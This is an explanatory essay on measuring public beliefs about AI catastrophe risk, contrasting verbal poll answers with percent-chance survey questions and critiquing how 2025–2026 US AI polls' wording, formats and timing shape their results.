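# Measuring public beliefs about AI risk with probability questions

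## What a verbal answer leaves out and a probability records

Polling firms usually ask people to answer questions about the dangers of artificial intelligence (AI) in words, by saying whether they are "very concerned" or "not too concerned", or whether a disaster is "likely" or "unlikely". For more than thirty years, economists who survey households about jobs, incomes and prices have instead asked for the chances, out of 100, that something will happen. Researchers can do much more with a numerical answer.

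In a typical AI poll, Yahoo/YouGov (2025) asked 1,770 American adults how likely it was that various predictions about AI would come true "at some point in the future". One prediction was that AI will destroy humanity. Twenty per cent chose "very likely", 34 per cent "somewhat likely", 32 per cent "not very likely" and 14 per cent "not likely at all".

Two people among the 34 per cent could have ticked the same box with very different probabilities in mind. One might put the chance at 20 per cent but think "not very likely" too mild a phrase when the outcome is the end of humanity. The other might put it at 70 per cent but keep "very likely" for things that are almost certain. They would probably disagree about how much money and effort prevention is worth, but readers of the published table could not tell them apart.

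The number each of them has in mind is a subjective probability, a person's own judgement of how likely something is, from 0 to 100 per cent. It need not rest on a record of past cases, and other people need not share it. A verbal question, like the one above, asks for an answer in words, while a percent-chance question asks for the number itself, usually in the form "What do you think is the percent chance that" some event will occur. Where the outcome is a quantity and not a yes or no, researchers can use one or more distributional questions to work out a respondent's probabilities for a range of outcomes. Dominitz and Manski (1994), in *Using Expectations Data to Study Subjective Income Expectations*, asked for the chance that a household's income over the next year would fall below each of four increasing amounts. Someone who answers 10, 30, 80 and 100 per cent for $30,000, $35,000, $40,000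 and $50,000 has put a 50 per cent chance on an income between $35,000 and $40,000.

The two people who meant 20 and 70 per cent are invented, but people do read such phrases very differently. Collins, in *How likely is “likely”?*, reports a survey in which 1,700 people attached percentages to common expressions. The middle 90 per cent of answers ran from 55 to 90 per cent for "likely" and from 20 to 80 per cent for "real possibility". In *There's a realistic possibility you'll read this*, the epidemiologist Adam Kucharski reports on an online quiz that put 19 phrases to more than 5,000 people. Answers varied most for "realistic possibility", which British officials define as a 40 to 50 per cent chance. The participants chose to take a quiz about probability words, so they are not a cross-section of the public, whose answers might well vary more. Twenty per cent would be an unusual reading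 of "likely" alone, but "somewhat likely", as one of only four options, presumably allows a wider range of readings.

Even if everyone agreed on what the words meant, a choice of four verbal answers would give little information. In the Yahoo/YouGov poll, 53 per cent of respondents gave a "likely" answer and 47 per cent an "unlikely" one. If everyone used "likely" for chances above 50 per cent and "unlikely" for chances below it, the average subjective probability could be anywhere from 0.53 × 50 + 0.47 × 0 = 26.5 per cent to 0.53 × 100 + 0.47 × 50 = 76.5 per cent. This range is 50 points wide however the sample splits. Charles Manski, an economist at Northwestern University, derived a formal limit of this kind in 1990 for yes/no questions about people's intentions. *Measuring Expectations* (Manski 2004), the review article that set out the case for probability questions, returns to the problem.

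### Uncertainty and disagreement

Probability questions also make it possible to separate individual uncertainty from disagreement between people, which a verbal poll mixes up. Suppose two towns of 1,000 people are asked for the chance that AI will cause a disaster by some date. In the first town, everyone says 50 per cent. In the second, 500 people say 0 and 500 say 100. The average is 50 per cent in both, but people in the first town all agree and are completely unsure what will happen, while the second town is split into two camps that are each certain.

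The first town has a great deal of within-person uncertainty, which is how widely one respondent spreads his or her own probabilities over the outcomes. The second has a great deal of disagreement, which is how far respondents' central estimates differ from one another. For an event that either happens or does not, the arithmetic is simple. Write a person's probability as a fraction p. That person's uncertainty is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at even odds and zero at 0 or 1. Disagreement is the variance of p across the population. If m is the population's average p, then

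average of p(1 − p) + variance of p = m(1 − m).

The total is 0.25 in both towns, all of it uncertainty in the first and all of it disagreement in the second. In a third town, where half the people say 20 per cent and half say 80, uncertainty is 0.16 and disagreement is 0.09. The average answer determines the total, but only the individual answers show how much of it is uncertainty and how much is disagreement. A pollster who offered the first town a choice between "likely" and "unlikely" would learn even less. People at even odds would have to pick a side more or less at random, so about half would choose each, and the result would look the same as in the second town.

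Dominitz and Manski fitted a curve to each person's four answers. They used its median as the central estimate and its interquartile range, the span of the middle half of the distribution, as the measure of uncertainty. Of the 437 respondents with usable answers, 152 had a median between $20,000 and $40,000. The fitted range was zero for 28 of those 152, who had in effect given a single figure, and $25,000 or more for 13 others. A survey that collected only best guesses would have put them all in the same group.

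### Why economists refused to ask, and then asked

Psychologists were comparing stated probabilities with outcomes as early as 1906. Economists came to the subject late because they were trained to trust what people do over what they say, so they preferred to infer beliefs from purchases, savings and career choices.

Manski looked for the evidence behind this taboo and found it meagre. In 1946 the economist Fritz Machlup attacked colleagues who interviewed businessmen about expected costs and revenues. In the same decade the Federal Reserve Board, which runs the American central bank, began to pay for annual household surveys by the University of Michigan that asked people whether they would be making more or less money in a year. A committee appointed by the Board concluded in 1955 that such answers were of doubtful value for predicting behaviour. The Michigan researchers replied that the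 data helped to predict total consumer spending even if they failed for individuals. A quarrelsome conference followed, and a long 1964 study by F. Thomas Juster of the National Bureau of Economic Research was largely negative. By the middle of the 1960s most economists considered the matter closed.

In *Consumer Buying Intentions and Purchase Probability*, Juster (1966) argued that buying-intentions surveys had asked the wrong question. When a shopper says yes to "Do you intend to buy a car?", the answer means only that the chance of buying is high enough to make yes a better answer than no. Most people who go on to buy a car had said no, and a yes/no question cannot detect a rise in their chances from 5 to 10 per cent. Juster instead offered a scale of eleven steps, each with a phrase and a number, from "Certainly, Practically Certain (99 in 100)" down to "No Chance, Almost No Chance (1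 in 100)". He noted that the mean answer could then serve as a forecast of the purchase rate. These probabilities explained about twice as much of the variation in car purchases as the yes/no intentions did. Market researchers took up the idea, but economists ignored it for a quarter of a century.

They changed their minds, or at least Manski did, because choices alone do not reveal beliefs. Different combinations of beliefs and preferences can lead to the same choice. Manski's example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum of money and the other either accepts or leaves both with nothing. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters took this as a sign of fairness. Manski worked out the best offer for six imaginary proposers, combining two sets of preferences (selfish and fair) with three sets of beliefs about which offers the other player would accept. Four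 of the six offered exactly half, including two selfish ones who expected the other player to reject a smaller share.

Economists usually avoided asking people about their expectations by assuming "rational expectations", meaning that people know the true odds. Manski doubted this. Labour economists with large datasets disagree about how much schooling raises earnings, so it would be strange if seventeen-year-olds knew the answer. Dominitz and Manski accepted the 1950s criticisms of asking people, but argued that they applied only to vague questions, not to precisely worded ones about chances out of 100. To the objection that respondents have no incentive to answer honestly, they replied that economists regularly use self-reported incomes, even though nobody pays people to report those truthfully either.

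Surveys with probability questions multiplied quickly from about 1990, and Manski (2017) lists them in *Survey Measurement of Probabilistic Macroeconomic Expectations*. The Bank of Italy's household survey began in 1989. The Health and Retirement Study, which follows older Americans, has included probability questions since its start in 1992, and each wave has about 25 to 35 of them, according to *Tail and Center Rounding of Probabilistic Expectations*. Dominitz and Manski's own Survey of Economic Expectations ran from 1993 to 2002. In June 2013 the Federal Reserve Bank of New York launched the Survey of Consumer Expectations, which asks about 1,300 heads of household every month about inflation, jobs and other topics. Each respondent stays for up to a year. The survey is still running, and Poleg charts its job-loss probabilities up to July 2026 in *Worker Anxiety Index (Components)*.

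Many researchers had told Manski at the outset that probability questions would not work because people would refuse to answer or would answer only 0, 50 or 100. But response rates were at least as high as for verbal questions, and respondents used the whole scale, although they mostly rounded to multiples of 5 or 10. Interviewers helped by starting with a practice question on the chance of rain tomorrow.

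### Manski's case for numbers

Manski's general argument for probability questions is that researchers can compare numerical answers between people, check them for internal consistency, and compare them with what happens. His evidence comes mostly from well-defined events in respondents' own lives, such as losing a job. An AI catastrophe is neither well defined nor part of anyone's experience, so each of these claims needs testing on AI questions before anyone relies on it.

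Numerical answers are comparable because the scale is fixed. An answer of 70 is higher than an answer of 20 whoever gives it, whereas verbal scales can mislead even in comparisons of whole nations. Potter, Del Negro and colleagues (2017), in *The Advantages of Probabilistic Survey Questions*, describe a comparison by the economist Daniel McFadden in which 62 per cent of Danish men but only 14 per cent of French men called their health excellent, although the French lived two years longer. The objection to asking for numbers is that the number may be an artefact of the question. Some psychologists hold that people think about uncertainty in words, and Wintle, Fraser and colleagues (2019), in *Verbal probabilities*, note that people commonly prefer words to communicate it. In some experiments, answers such as "very likely" even predicted people's preferences and intentions better than percentages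 did. Manski replies that what people prefer matters less than what they are willing and able to do, and nearly all the participants in one set of experiments were willing to give numbers. That settles the point for events such as rain or redundancy, but it is much less clear whether a person who has never considered the chance of human extinction has a number to report or makes one up on the spot.

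Researchers can use the laws of probability to check whether a person's numerical answers are consistent. In an Australian panel survey, employees gave the chance that they would lose their job within a year and the chance that they would leave it voluntarily. One job cannot end both ways, so the two chances should not add up to more than 100. Dickerson and Green (2009), in *Fears and realisations of employment insecurity*, found that the total exceeded 100 in 5.3 per cent of cases, and that in 0.6 per cent the respondent was certain of both. The verbal answers in the Yahoo/YouGov poll don't allow the same check. In that poll, 61 per cent thought it likely that AI would never surpass human intelligence and 63 per cent thought it likely that AI would become too intellectually advanced for humans to control, so at least 24 per cent must have said "likely" to both. Some of them may have contradicted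 themselves, and others may have thought each prediction had about an even chance, which is coherent, but there is no way to tell how many did each.

Probabilities can also be compared with what happens, as Dickerson and Green did using a German panel survey. Until 1998 the survey asked workers how probable it was that they would lose their job in the next two years, and offered four answers from "definitely" to "definitely not". From 1999 it kept the question but replaced the answers with a scale from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. The numerical answers predicted job losses better than the verbal ones, including among the same 6,696 people who answered in both years. The comparison is imperfect because it includes only people with a job in both years. Of those who said 100 per cent, 42 per cent lost their job, the same share as among those who had earlier said "definitely". But the numerical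 scale allowed Dickerson and Green to measure the workers' error, which they could not do with answers such as "probably". Workers put the average risk at 21.4 per cent, and 9.7 per cent lost their jobs.

Checking answers against outcomes is the hardest of Manski's advantages to carry over to AI. Researchers can ask for the chance that unemployment will pass some level within two years, then check whether it did. They could not score a forecast that AI will destroy humanity at "some point in the future", because nobody would be left to do so if it happened, and the forecast has no deadline after which it could be judged wrong.

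## How current AI polls ask, and how their wording shapes the result

A missing deadline is only one reason published figures on public fear of AI are hard to interpret. Between August 2025 and September 2026, pollsters in the United States reported that 16, 27, 45, 53, 63 and 73 per cent of people named, expected or worried about an AI disaster on the scale of human extinction. Much of the spread comes from how the pollsters asked, though opinion may also have shifted over those months, and the firms did not all interview the same kinds of people.

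### Five formats

Pollsters most often use a concern scale. The longest series on extinction began when the online polling firm YouGov (2023) asked people how concerned they were, if at all, that AI might bring about "the end of the human race on Earth". The four main answers run from "very concerned" to "not at all concerned", and respondents can also choose "not sure". On 3 April 2023, 46 per cent of 20,810 adults were very or somewhat concerned. The share was 43 per cent that November, and MarketingProfs, a trade site, reported 36 per cent from YouGov's survey of late 2024. YouGov (2025) then found 37 per cent in March 2025 and 43 per cent in June. At the start of April 2026, after three years of rapid progress in AI, YouGov (2026) found 45 per cent, almost the same share as in April 2023.

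Other firms' concern scales give much higher figures. In the September 2026 release of Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73 per cent were concerned that future AI systems "could potentially threaten human survival". Verasight's *People worry AI could dominate humans* (2025) put concern about "AI dominating humans" at 69 per cent. Verasight offered three degrees of concern ("extremely", "very" and "somewhat") but only one answer for no concern ("not at all concerned"), whereas YouGov offers two answers on each side. Someone with a faint worry can tell YouGov "not very concerned", but on Verasight's scale would probably choose "somewhat", as 28 per cent did.

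Likelihood questions ask people how probable an outcome is rather than how they feel about it. The best-known result is from Yahoo/YouGov, where 53 per cent thought it likely that "AI will destroy humanity". *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026), from the American online magazine The Argument, reports that 27 per cent of registered voters thought it likely that humanity would go extinct because of AI.

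Politico and the London firm Public First asked instead about degrees of risk. According to The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), a news-agency report on the poll, 17 per cent of Americans called the destruction of humanity by advanced AI "almost certain", 20 per cent saw a "significant" risk and 26 per cent a moderate one. The agency added these together and described the total of 63 per cent as about two-thirds. That total would include both people who consider a 5 per cent chance of extinction a moderate risk and people who think extinction is almost certain.

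A forced-balance question asks people to weigh AI's good side against its bad. Pew Research Center (2026) asks whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes people more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or equally both. Quinnipiac University's March 2026 poll, *The Age of Artificial Intelligence*, asked whether AI would do more harm or more good in people's day-to-day lives. These questions measure people's net attitude toward AI and give almost no information about whether they expect a catastrophe. Someone can expect AI to ruin schools and flood the internet with fakes without having thought about human extinction.

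In the last format, people choose from a list. YouGov (2025) asked people to pick up to three of the most likely causes of human extinction. Nuclear war came first (55 per cent), followed by climate change (34), a pandemic (26), an asteroid (22) and robots or AI (16). When YouGov used the same list across Western countries, between 9 and 16 per cent of people in each country chose AI.

| Format | Pollster and dates | Sample | Subject | Result |
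|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concern scale | YouGov, 31 March–2 April 2026 | 1,099 adult citizens | AI causing "the end of the human race" | 45% very or somewhat concerned |
| Concern scale | Verasight, 30 July–4 August 2025 | 1,509 adults | "AI dominating humans" | 69% at least somewhat concerned |
| Concern scale | Quinnipiac University, released 30 September 2026 | Adults nationwide | Future AI threatening human survival | 73% very or somewhat concerned |
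| Likelihood words | Yahoo/YouGov, 23–27 October 2025 | 1,770 adults | "AI will destroy humanity" | 53% very or somewhat likely |
| Likelihood words | The Argument, 29 May–3 June 2026 | 3,008 registered voters | Extinction because of AI | 27% likely |
| Graded risk | Politico/Public First, in The Express Tribune, 13–15 September 2026 | 2,064 adults | Advanced AI destroying humanity | 63% at least a moderate risk |
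| Forced balance | Pew Research Center, 22–28 June 2026 | Adults nationwide | Growing use of AI in daily life | 52% more concerned than excited, 9% the reverse |
| Forced balance | Quinnipiac University, 19–23 March 2026 | 1,397 adults | Effect on day-to-day life | 55% more harm than good |
| Pick from a list | YouGov, 14–16 August 2025 | 1,128 adult citizens | Likeliest causes of human extinction | 16% chose AI |

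### What separates 16 per cent from 73

Some of these gaps would remain even if the same people answered every question honestly. A person may think AI quite likely to end humanity and still put nuclear war, climate change and a pandemic ahead of it. She would count towards Yahoo/YouGov's 53 per cent but not the 16 per cent, because a list shows how people rank dangers rather than how large each one seems to them.

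In Quinnipiac's March poll, 80 per cent were concerned about AI and 35 per cent were excited about it, so at least 15 per cent were both. Pew's question would have made those people choose one side or the middle option, which 37 per cent of its respondents chose. Quinnipiac's 80 per cent and Pew's 52 per cent could therefore describe the same public.

Nobody can say exactly how much of the remaining spread comes from wording, because the polls' dates and samples also differ. Yahoo/YouGov interviewed adults in October 2025, and The Argument polled registered voters seven months later. The shares who thought extinction or destruction "likely" were 26 points apart. Sampling error of three or four points cannot explain that gap, but the different populations, the different answer options and the intervening news might all have contributed.

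The closest comparison is between two YouGov polls taken days apart. On 8–11 August 2025, YouGov (2025) found that 32 per cent of adult citizens expected AI's effects on society to be positive. On 14–16 August, it asked a new sample whether AI's benefits to society outweighed its drawbacks, and 25 per cent said yes. The seven-point difference is a little more than chance would usually produce with about 1,100 people in each sample. But it is much smaller than the gaps between formats in the table, which suggests that ordinary rewording matters less than changing what respondents have to judge.

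### Concern and probability

Even careful phrasing would not remove the ambiguity in a concern scale. In a comment on the Effective Altruism Forum post *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it*, a reader pointed out that YouGov's question has two meanings. People may report how worried they are given how likely they think extinction is, or how bad extinction would be if it happened. On the second reading, someone who puts the chance at one in a million could naturally answer "very concerned."

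YouGov's data suggest that differences in concern about extinction do not mostly reflect differences in perceived probability, even if nearly everybody thinks extinction terrible. In April 2023 YouGov asked 1,000 adult citizens how likely they thought each of nine possible causes of human extinction was, and how concerned they were about it. For nuclear weapons the two measures nearly agreed, with 70 per cent calling them at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity and 66 per cent at least somewhat concerned. But 62 per cent thought an act of God likely to do it and only 42 per cent were concerned, although the outcome would be the same. Some believers presumably expect such an end without dreading it, or see no point in worrying about something they cannot prevent.

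For AI, the figures were 44 per cent likely and 46 per cent concerned. The near match does not show that concern can stand in for probability, because the two totals could be made up of different people. Among adults under 30, 62 per cent were concerned about human extinction from any cause, against 29 per cent of those aged 65 and over, but YouGov noted that the age gap in perceived likelihood was narrower. A pollster who read concern as probability would therefore overstate how far the generations disagree about the odds.

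Concern also differs from priority. In The Argument's poll, 27 per cent of voters thought extinction likely but only 6 per cent named AI among their two most important issues, and 25 per cent thought extinction likely without naming AI. Someone who expects the catastrophe in two hundred years, or who thinks politicians can do nothing about it, might reasonably put the price of food first, though the magazine's headline was that these voters "don't care".

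### What "likely" does to the average

Likelihood words at least refer to probability, but people attach very different numbers to them, as the surveys by Collins and Kucharski showed. The earlier range for Yahoo/YouGov's average, 26.5 to 76.5 per cent, rests on the generous assumption that everyone switches from "unlikely" to "likely" at 50 per cent. To see how much depends on that, write s for the share who say "likely" and t for the probability at which people switch to that word. Then

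s × t ≤ average probability ≤ s + (1 − s) × t.

If s is the share of respondents who said "likely" and t is the lowest probability people describe that way, the average probability is lowest when everyone who said "likely" puts it at exactly t and everyone else puts it at zero. It is highest when the "likely" group puts it at 100 per cent and the rest put it just under t. If s is 0.53 and people start to say "somewhat likely" at 20 per cent, the average lies between 10.6 and 62.4 per cent.

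There is good evidence that many people call an event "somewhat likely" even when they think its probability is below 50 per cent. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 70 per cent thought nuclear weapons at least somewhat likely to end humanity and 62 per cent thought the same of an act of God, so at least 32 per cent must have said it of both. Because humanity can end only once, these people cannot have believed that each cause had a better than even chance, unless they counted the same event under both. In the same poll, a quarter of Americans thought it at least somewhat likely that an alien invasion would wipe out humanity. It is easier to believe that some people used "somewhat likely" for very small chances, or answered without much thought, than that a quarter of Americans expected this to happen.

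Yahoo/YouGov's four answers contain more information than the two-way split, and they would narrow the range of possible averages if everyone used them alike. If "not likely at all" covers 0 to 25 per cent, "not very likely" 25 to 50, "somewhat likely" 50 to 75 and "very likely" 75 to 100, then shares of 14, 32, 34 and 20 per cent put the average probability between 40 and 65 per cent. But people may use stronger words at lower odds when the question is about extinction. If the same answers cover 0 to 1, 1 to 10, 10 to 50 and 50 to 100 per cent, the average lies between about 14 and 40 per cent. The published percentages fit both cases. A government might well plan differently if it thought the public put the risk at 15 per cent rather than 60, but it could not learn from this poll which figure was closer.

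A two-way choice is worse. In September 2026, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human …* (2026) asked Britons to choose between "a realistic or unrealistic prospect". Participants in Kucharski's quiz interpreted "realistic" differently, and for a danger this large, one person may consider a 1 per cent chance realistic while another reserves the word for something close to an even chance.

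### Deadlines and definitions

YouGov's concern question has no deadline either. Someone can be "very concerned" whether they expect machines to replace humanity before 2030 or in ten thousand years. In YouGov's April 2023 poll, 18 per cent said the end of the human race from any cause was at least somewhat likely within ten years, and 51 per cent said so for the next thousand. That 33-point gap between time horizons is as large as most of the differences between formats.

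Pollsters set time frames on other AI questions. Pew asks about jobs "over the next 20 years", and Annenberg Public Policy Center (2026), at the University of Pennsylvania, asks about AI's impact on the country over the next ten. Extinction questions seem to have lacked time frames largely by custom. YouGov added them in 2023 without any unusual technique.

The event is often just as vague. "Destroy humanity" could mean that everyone dies, that civilisation collapses and a few million people survive, or that people lose whatever makes them human. "Dominating humans" could describe an army of robots or phones that people can't stop using. Quinnipiac's phrase includes both "could" and "potentially", and something can be a threat without ever causing harm. A person who thinks the chance of extinction is tiny can sensibly tell Quinnipiac that she is somewhat concerned, so its 73 per cent and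 YouGov's 45 per cent need not conflict.

### Agreement, premises and order

Survey researchers have long worried about agreement bias, the tendency of some people to agree with whatever statement a pollster puts to them. AI polls show some signs of it. Yahoo/YouGov listed five predictions about AI, and a majority called each one likely, including that AI will help to cure cancer and stop climate change (60 per cent) and that it will destroy humanity. In the question just before, only 47 per cent had said that AI's effect on humanity would be mostly negative. So at least 5 or 6 per cent of the sample thought AI was likely to destroy humanity but did not expect its effect to be mostly negative.

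Results also seem to depend on which of two opposite statements a poll uses. In October 2025, 61 per cent of Yahoo/YouGov's respondents called it likely that AI would "never surpass human intelligence". Five months later, YouGov asked how likely it was that AI would eventually become more intelligent than people, and 54 per cent answered that it was likely or had already happened. The shares for opposite statements should total at most about 100 per cent, but these total 115, even though 19 per cent of the later sample chose "not sure". The excess is not a clean measure of agreement bias, the tendency to agree with whatever statement is presented, because the polls sampled different people at different times and some respondents may again have used "likely" for chances well below 50 per cent. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Public Attitudes on AI* (2026) found that 69.5 per cent agreed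 that AI in science and technology would have harmful unintended outcomes and 51.7 per cent that it would have valuable ones. Both could be true, so agreement bias need not have played a part.

The proper test is a split-sample experiment, in which one randomly chosen half of the sample gets the statement and the other half gets its reverse. This would add almost nothing to the cost of a poll. Yahoo/YouGov gave every respondent the same five AI predictions, but it did split the sample for another question in the same October questionnaire, about demolishing the East Wing of the White House. One half was given a quotation from President Trump in favour of the demolition, and approval was 26 per cent in both halves.

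Pollsters can also build a premise into the question. Future of Life Institute (2025), a group that campaigns for limits on advanced AI, reported from a survey of 2,000 adults that half thought it very likely that advanced AI would cause significant harm to humanity "if developed without proper safeguards". The answers depend heavily on that condition. Suppose a respondent puts the chance of harm without safeguards at 80 per cent, but thinks there is only a 10 per cent chance that companies will go without them. She also thinks proper safeguards would prevent the harm. She can honestly answer "very likely", although her overall probability is 0.8 × 0.1, or 8 per cent. A newspaper that reported her answer without the condition would make her estimate seem ten times higher than it is.

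Loaded context does not always have a large effect, though. The best experiment on an AI question is the one YouGov ran in April 2023 on a six-month pause in AI development. Its original question had mentioned an open letter from more than 1,000 technology leaders and their fears of "profound risks to society and humanity". The firm then assigned respondents at random to that wording, to a bare question, or to a version that added the critics' reply:

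- With the letter alone, 61 per cent supported a pause and 19 per cent opposed it.
- With no arguments, 57 per cent supported it and 22 per cent opposed it.
- With both sides, 60 per cent supported it and 20 per cent opposed it.

YouGov concluded that the differences among the wordings it tried had little effect. But about 333 people saw each version, so differences of up to about seven points could arise by chance, and the experiment could have detected only a large effect. The original wording drew 61 per cent support in the experiment, but 69 per cent about a week earlier, shortly after the letter appeared. This eight-point gap is twice the largest difference between wordings.

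Question order could matter too. The first YouGov poll asked about extinction straight after the question that quoted the "profound risks", and critics on social media objected. The second poll moved the pause question to the end, asked about extinction in general first, listed AI among nine causes, and asked about concern only if respondents had not called extinction by AI impossible. Concern was again 46 per cent. That is reassuring, but YouGov changed several things at once and randomised none of them, so an increase from one change could have cancelled a decrease from another.

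In that second poll, 43 per cent were concerned about the end of the human race before the poll mentioned any cause, but 66 per cent were concerned about nuclear weapons ending it once the poll had named them. Three years later, YouGov found 41 per cent concerned that "a technology" would end the human race, slightly fewer than the 45 per cent who were concerned about AI alone that spring, although that difference is within the margin of error. YouGov calls this the conjunction fallacy, the mistake of judging a specific event more probable than a broader one that includes it. The label does not quite fit, because concern is not a probability, and it is not illogical to feel more alarmed by a specific threat than by an abstract one. If the respondents had given percentages, researchers could have checked whether they were contradicting themselves.

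### People who are not sure, and people who are not reading

Yahoo/YouGov did not offer a "not sure" option on its AI predictions, although it did on most other questions in the same survey. Just before the predictions, 13 per cent had chosen "not sure" when asked about AI's effect on humanity. When YouGov has offered the option on questions about extinction, 13 per cent chose it in April 2023, 11 per cent in November 2023 and 18 per cent in April 2026. Only 2 per cent of Quinnipiac's respondents gave no opinion on human survival.

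Differences in the share of people answering "not sure" account for part of the gap between firms. Excluding the 18 per cent who were not sure raises concern in YouGov's poll from 45 per cent to about 55. Excluding the same group raises Quinnipiac's figure from 73 per cent to 74 or 75. The gap then shrinks from 28 points to about 20, assuming undecided people, if pushed, would divide like everyone else. They might not, because people who have never thought about the subject may well pick "somewhat concerned", which sounds moderate but counts as concern on both firms' scales. In a likelihood question, they can also answer as if the matter were a coin toss. Percent-chance questions have the same problem, with answers clustering at 50.

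Most of these polls also rely on opt-in panels, made up of volunteers who sign up to take surveys, often for small payments. YouGov selects respondents from its panel to resemble the adult population and then weights them. In April 2026 the weights ran from 0.051 to 5.017, so one person's answers could count nearly a hundred times as much as another's. Annenberg uses a probability-based panel, whose members are chosen at random. Its February and March 2026 wave had 1,330 adults and a margin of error of 3.5 points (Annenberg Public Policy Center, 2026). Quinnipiac's interviewers dial random telephone numbers and speak to whoever they reach.

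Volunteers answering a long questionnaire sometimes click without reading, so polling firms include attention checks, which are questions with an obvious right answer. Two polls for campaign groups, AIPI's *AI Toplines* (2026) and Future of Life Institute's *AI Principles* (2026), each interviewed about 1,000 likely voters over two days and weighted them by whether they had passed such checks. Sponsorship by a campaign group mainly affects which questions are asked and which results are published, and does not make the sample worse. Commercial firms also choose which results to publish. YouGov, for example, noted that it had left 55 questions out of its April 2026 release.

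The effect of careless clicking depends on how common an answer is. Suppose 5 per cent of a sample choose at random among four options, two of which count as "likely". These respondents add 2.5 points to the "likely" total. If 53 per cent of the attentive respondents said "likely", the published figure would be almost the same, at 52.9 per cent. If only 1 per cent of them did, the published figure would be about 3.5 per cent, and most of the "likely" answers would be random. In YouGov's list of extinction causes, 3 per cent chose a zombie apocalypse, presumably because some were joking and others were answering carelessly.

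### Polls that follow the news

In September 2026, AI executives publicly warned about the dangers of their own technology, and several polls appeared within three weeks. YouGov asked Britons its "realistic prospect" question on 10 September, and its *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* presented its findings as a response to that week's warnings. Public First polled for Politico from 13 to 15 September. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), published on 18 September, reported that most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) followed, with 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans calling the risks of AI very serious. Quinnipiac's release on 30 September opened by mentioning recent warnings about rogue AI agents.

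Editors want polls on whatever is in the news. A poll taken in a frightening week may measure that week's opinion accurately, but readers can mistake it for a settled view, or compare it with a poll from a quiet month and announce a trend. Quinnipiac had one question from before the warnings to compare with the new figures. The share expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives was 53 per cent, against 55 in March, so the alarm had made no visible difference on that question. The release gives no earlier figure to compare with its 73 per cent for human survival.

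Headlines can overstate what respondents said. Android Central (2025) turned Yahoo/YouGov's "somewhat likely" and "very likely" into a headline that most Americans think AI will destroy humanity one day, although 34 per cent had chosen only "somewhat likely". Bloomberg Government (2026) reported Quinnipiac's "more harm than good" result as *More Than Half of US Says AI Likely to Harm Them*. The question did not include the word "likely", and a person can expect AI to do slightly more harm than good overall without thinking it likely to harm her. Numerical answers would not stop journalists from doing this, though "the median answer was 10 per cent" would be harder to turn into "will".

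### The case for asking in words

Pollsters have decent reasons to keep using verbal questions, including speed. YouGov interviewed its 1,099 respondents in three days in April 2026, with a questionnaire of 85 numbered questions, including 55 it did not publish. A respondent can tick "somewhat concerned" in a few seconds. Percent-chance questions usually need an explanation and a practice question first, which would take the place of several other questions.

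Concern scales also have the advantage of being familiar. Respondents need no instructions, and a pollster can ask about very different worries on the same scale. In that April poll, 81 per cent were concerned about misleading deepfakes and 76 per cent about AI replacing human jobs, compared with the 45 per cent who feared the end of the human race. These comparisons are more trustworthy than the absolute levels, because each person applies their own meaning of "somewhat" consistently to every question.

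The strongest argument for keeping a poll's existing wording is the value of long series. Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?* points out that comparable long-run data on opinion about AI are rare, and relies on two repeated YouGov surveys for that reason. Quinnipiac University (2026) has tracked workers' fear of losing their jobs to AI since May 2023. Pew's series is longer still. The share more concerned than excited was 37 per cent in late 2021, when the wording was slightly different, and 38 per cent in December 2022. It jumped to 52 per cent by the summer of 2023, after chatbots had reached the general public, and has stayed between 50 and 52 per cent since. If a question exaggerates concern by the same amount every year, the exaggeration does not affect the trend. A firm that switched to better wording could no longer compare its new results directly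 with its old ones.

Repeating a question also reveals changes that cannot be seen in a single national figure. According to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, 42 per cent of liberals and 45 per cent of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity in 2023, compared with 61 and 44 per cent by September 2026. A verbal question was enough to detect this divergence.

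Such a trend does not establish that people now think the danger more probable, because the share who say "likely" can rise while the average probability falls. Suppose 43 out of 100 people say "likely" and each puts the probability at 90 per cent. A few years later, those 43 have lowered their estimates to 80 per cent but still say "likely", while ten others have moved from 45 to 55 per cent and switched from "unlikely" to "likely". If the remaining 47 have not changed their estimates, the poll would show a rise from 43 to 53 per cent, and news reports would describe growing alarm, although the average probability would have fallen by 3.3 points.

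## How a survey obtains a whole distribution

If an event either happens or does not, a survey needs only one probability from each person. But the unemployment rate and many other things that AI may change can take any value on a scale, so survey economists need several linked answers from each person to obtain a whole distribution.

An invented respondent makes survey methods easier to compare. Respondent A expects the US unemployment rate at the start of 2030 to be fairly ordinary, but she thinks AI might put a lot of people out of work. If she divided 100 points according to how likely each outcome seemed, she would put 10 on a rate of 2 to 4 per cent, 40 on 4 to 6, 25 on 6 to 8, 15 on 8 to 12 and 10 on 12 to 20. A survey has to obtain this distribution from her, although she has probably never put it into numbers.

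### Teaching the scale

Interviewers for the Survey of Economic Expectations began with a short script, which Manski reprints. They told people to think about the whole range of possible outcomes and to answer with a number from 0 to 100. They explained that 2 or 5 per cent could mean "almost no chance", 20 "not much chance", 45 or 55 a "pretty even chance", 80 a "very good chance" and 95 or 98 "almost certain". For practice, they then asked for "the percent chance (what are the chances out of 100)" of rain the next day.

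By mentioning 2 and 98, the interviewers showed people that they didn't have to use round numbers, and by describing an even chance as 45 or 55, they avoided suggesting 50. But examples can also steer people's answers. Someone who believes there is almost no chance that AI will end humanity has just heard "almost no chance" paired with 2 or 5 per cent, which may be thousands of times higher than the chance she has in mind.

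People also need to have the same thing in mind when they give their numbers. Before launching its consumer survey, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York tested the University of Michigan's question about whether "prices in general" will go up. When a small group thought aloud while answering, some had inflation in mind and others their own shopping. In a larger internet survey, people who thought about their own purchases expected larger price increases. The bank decided to ask about "the rate of inflation" instead. Michigan's horizon of "the next 5 to 10 years" was also ambiguous, as some people took it to mean five years and others ten, according to Potter and colleagues. The New York survey names the months in which a twelve-month period begins and ends.

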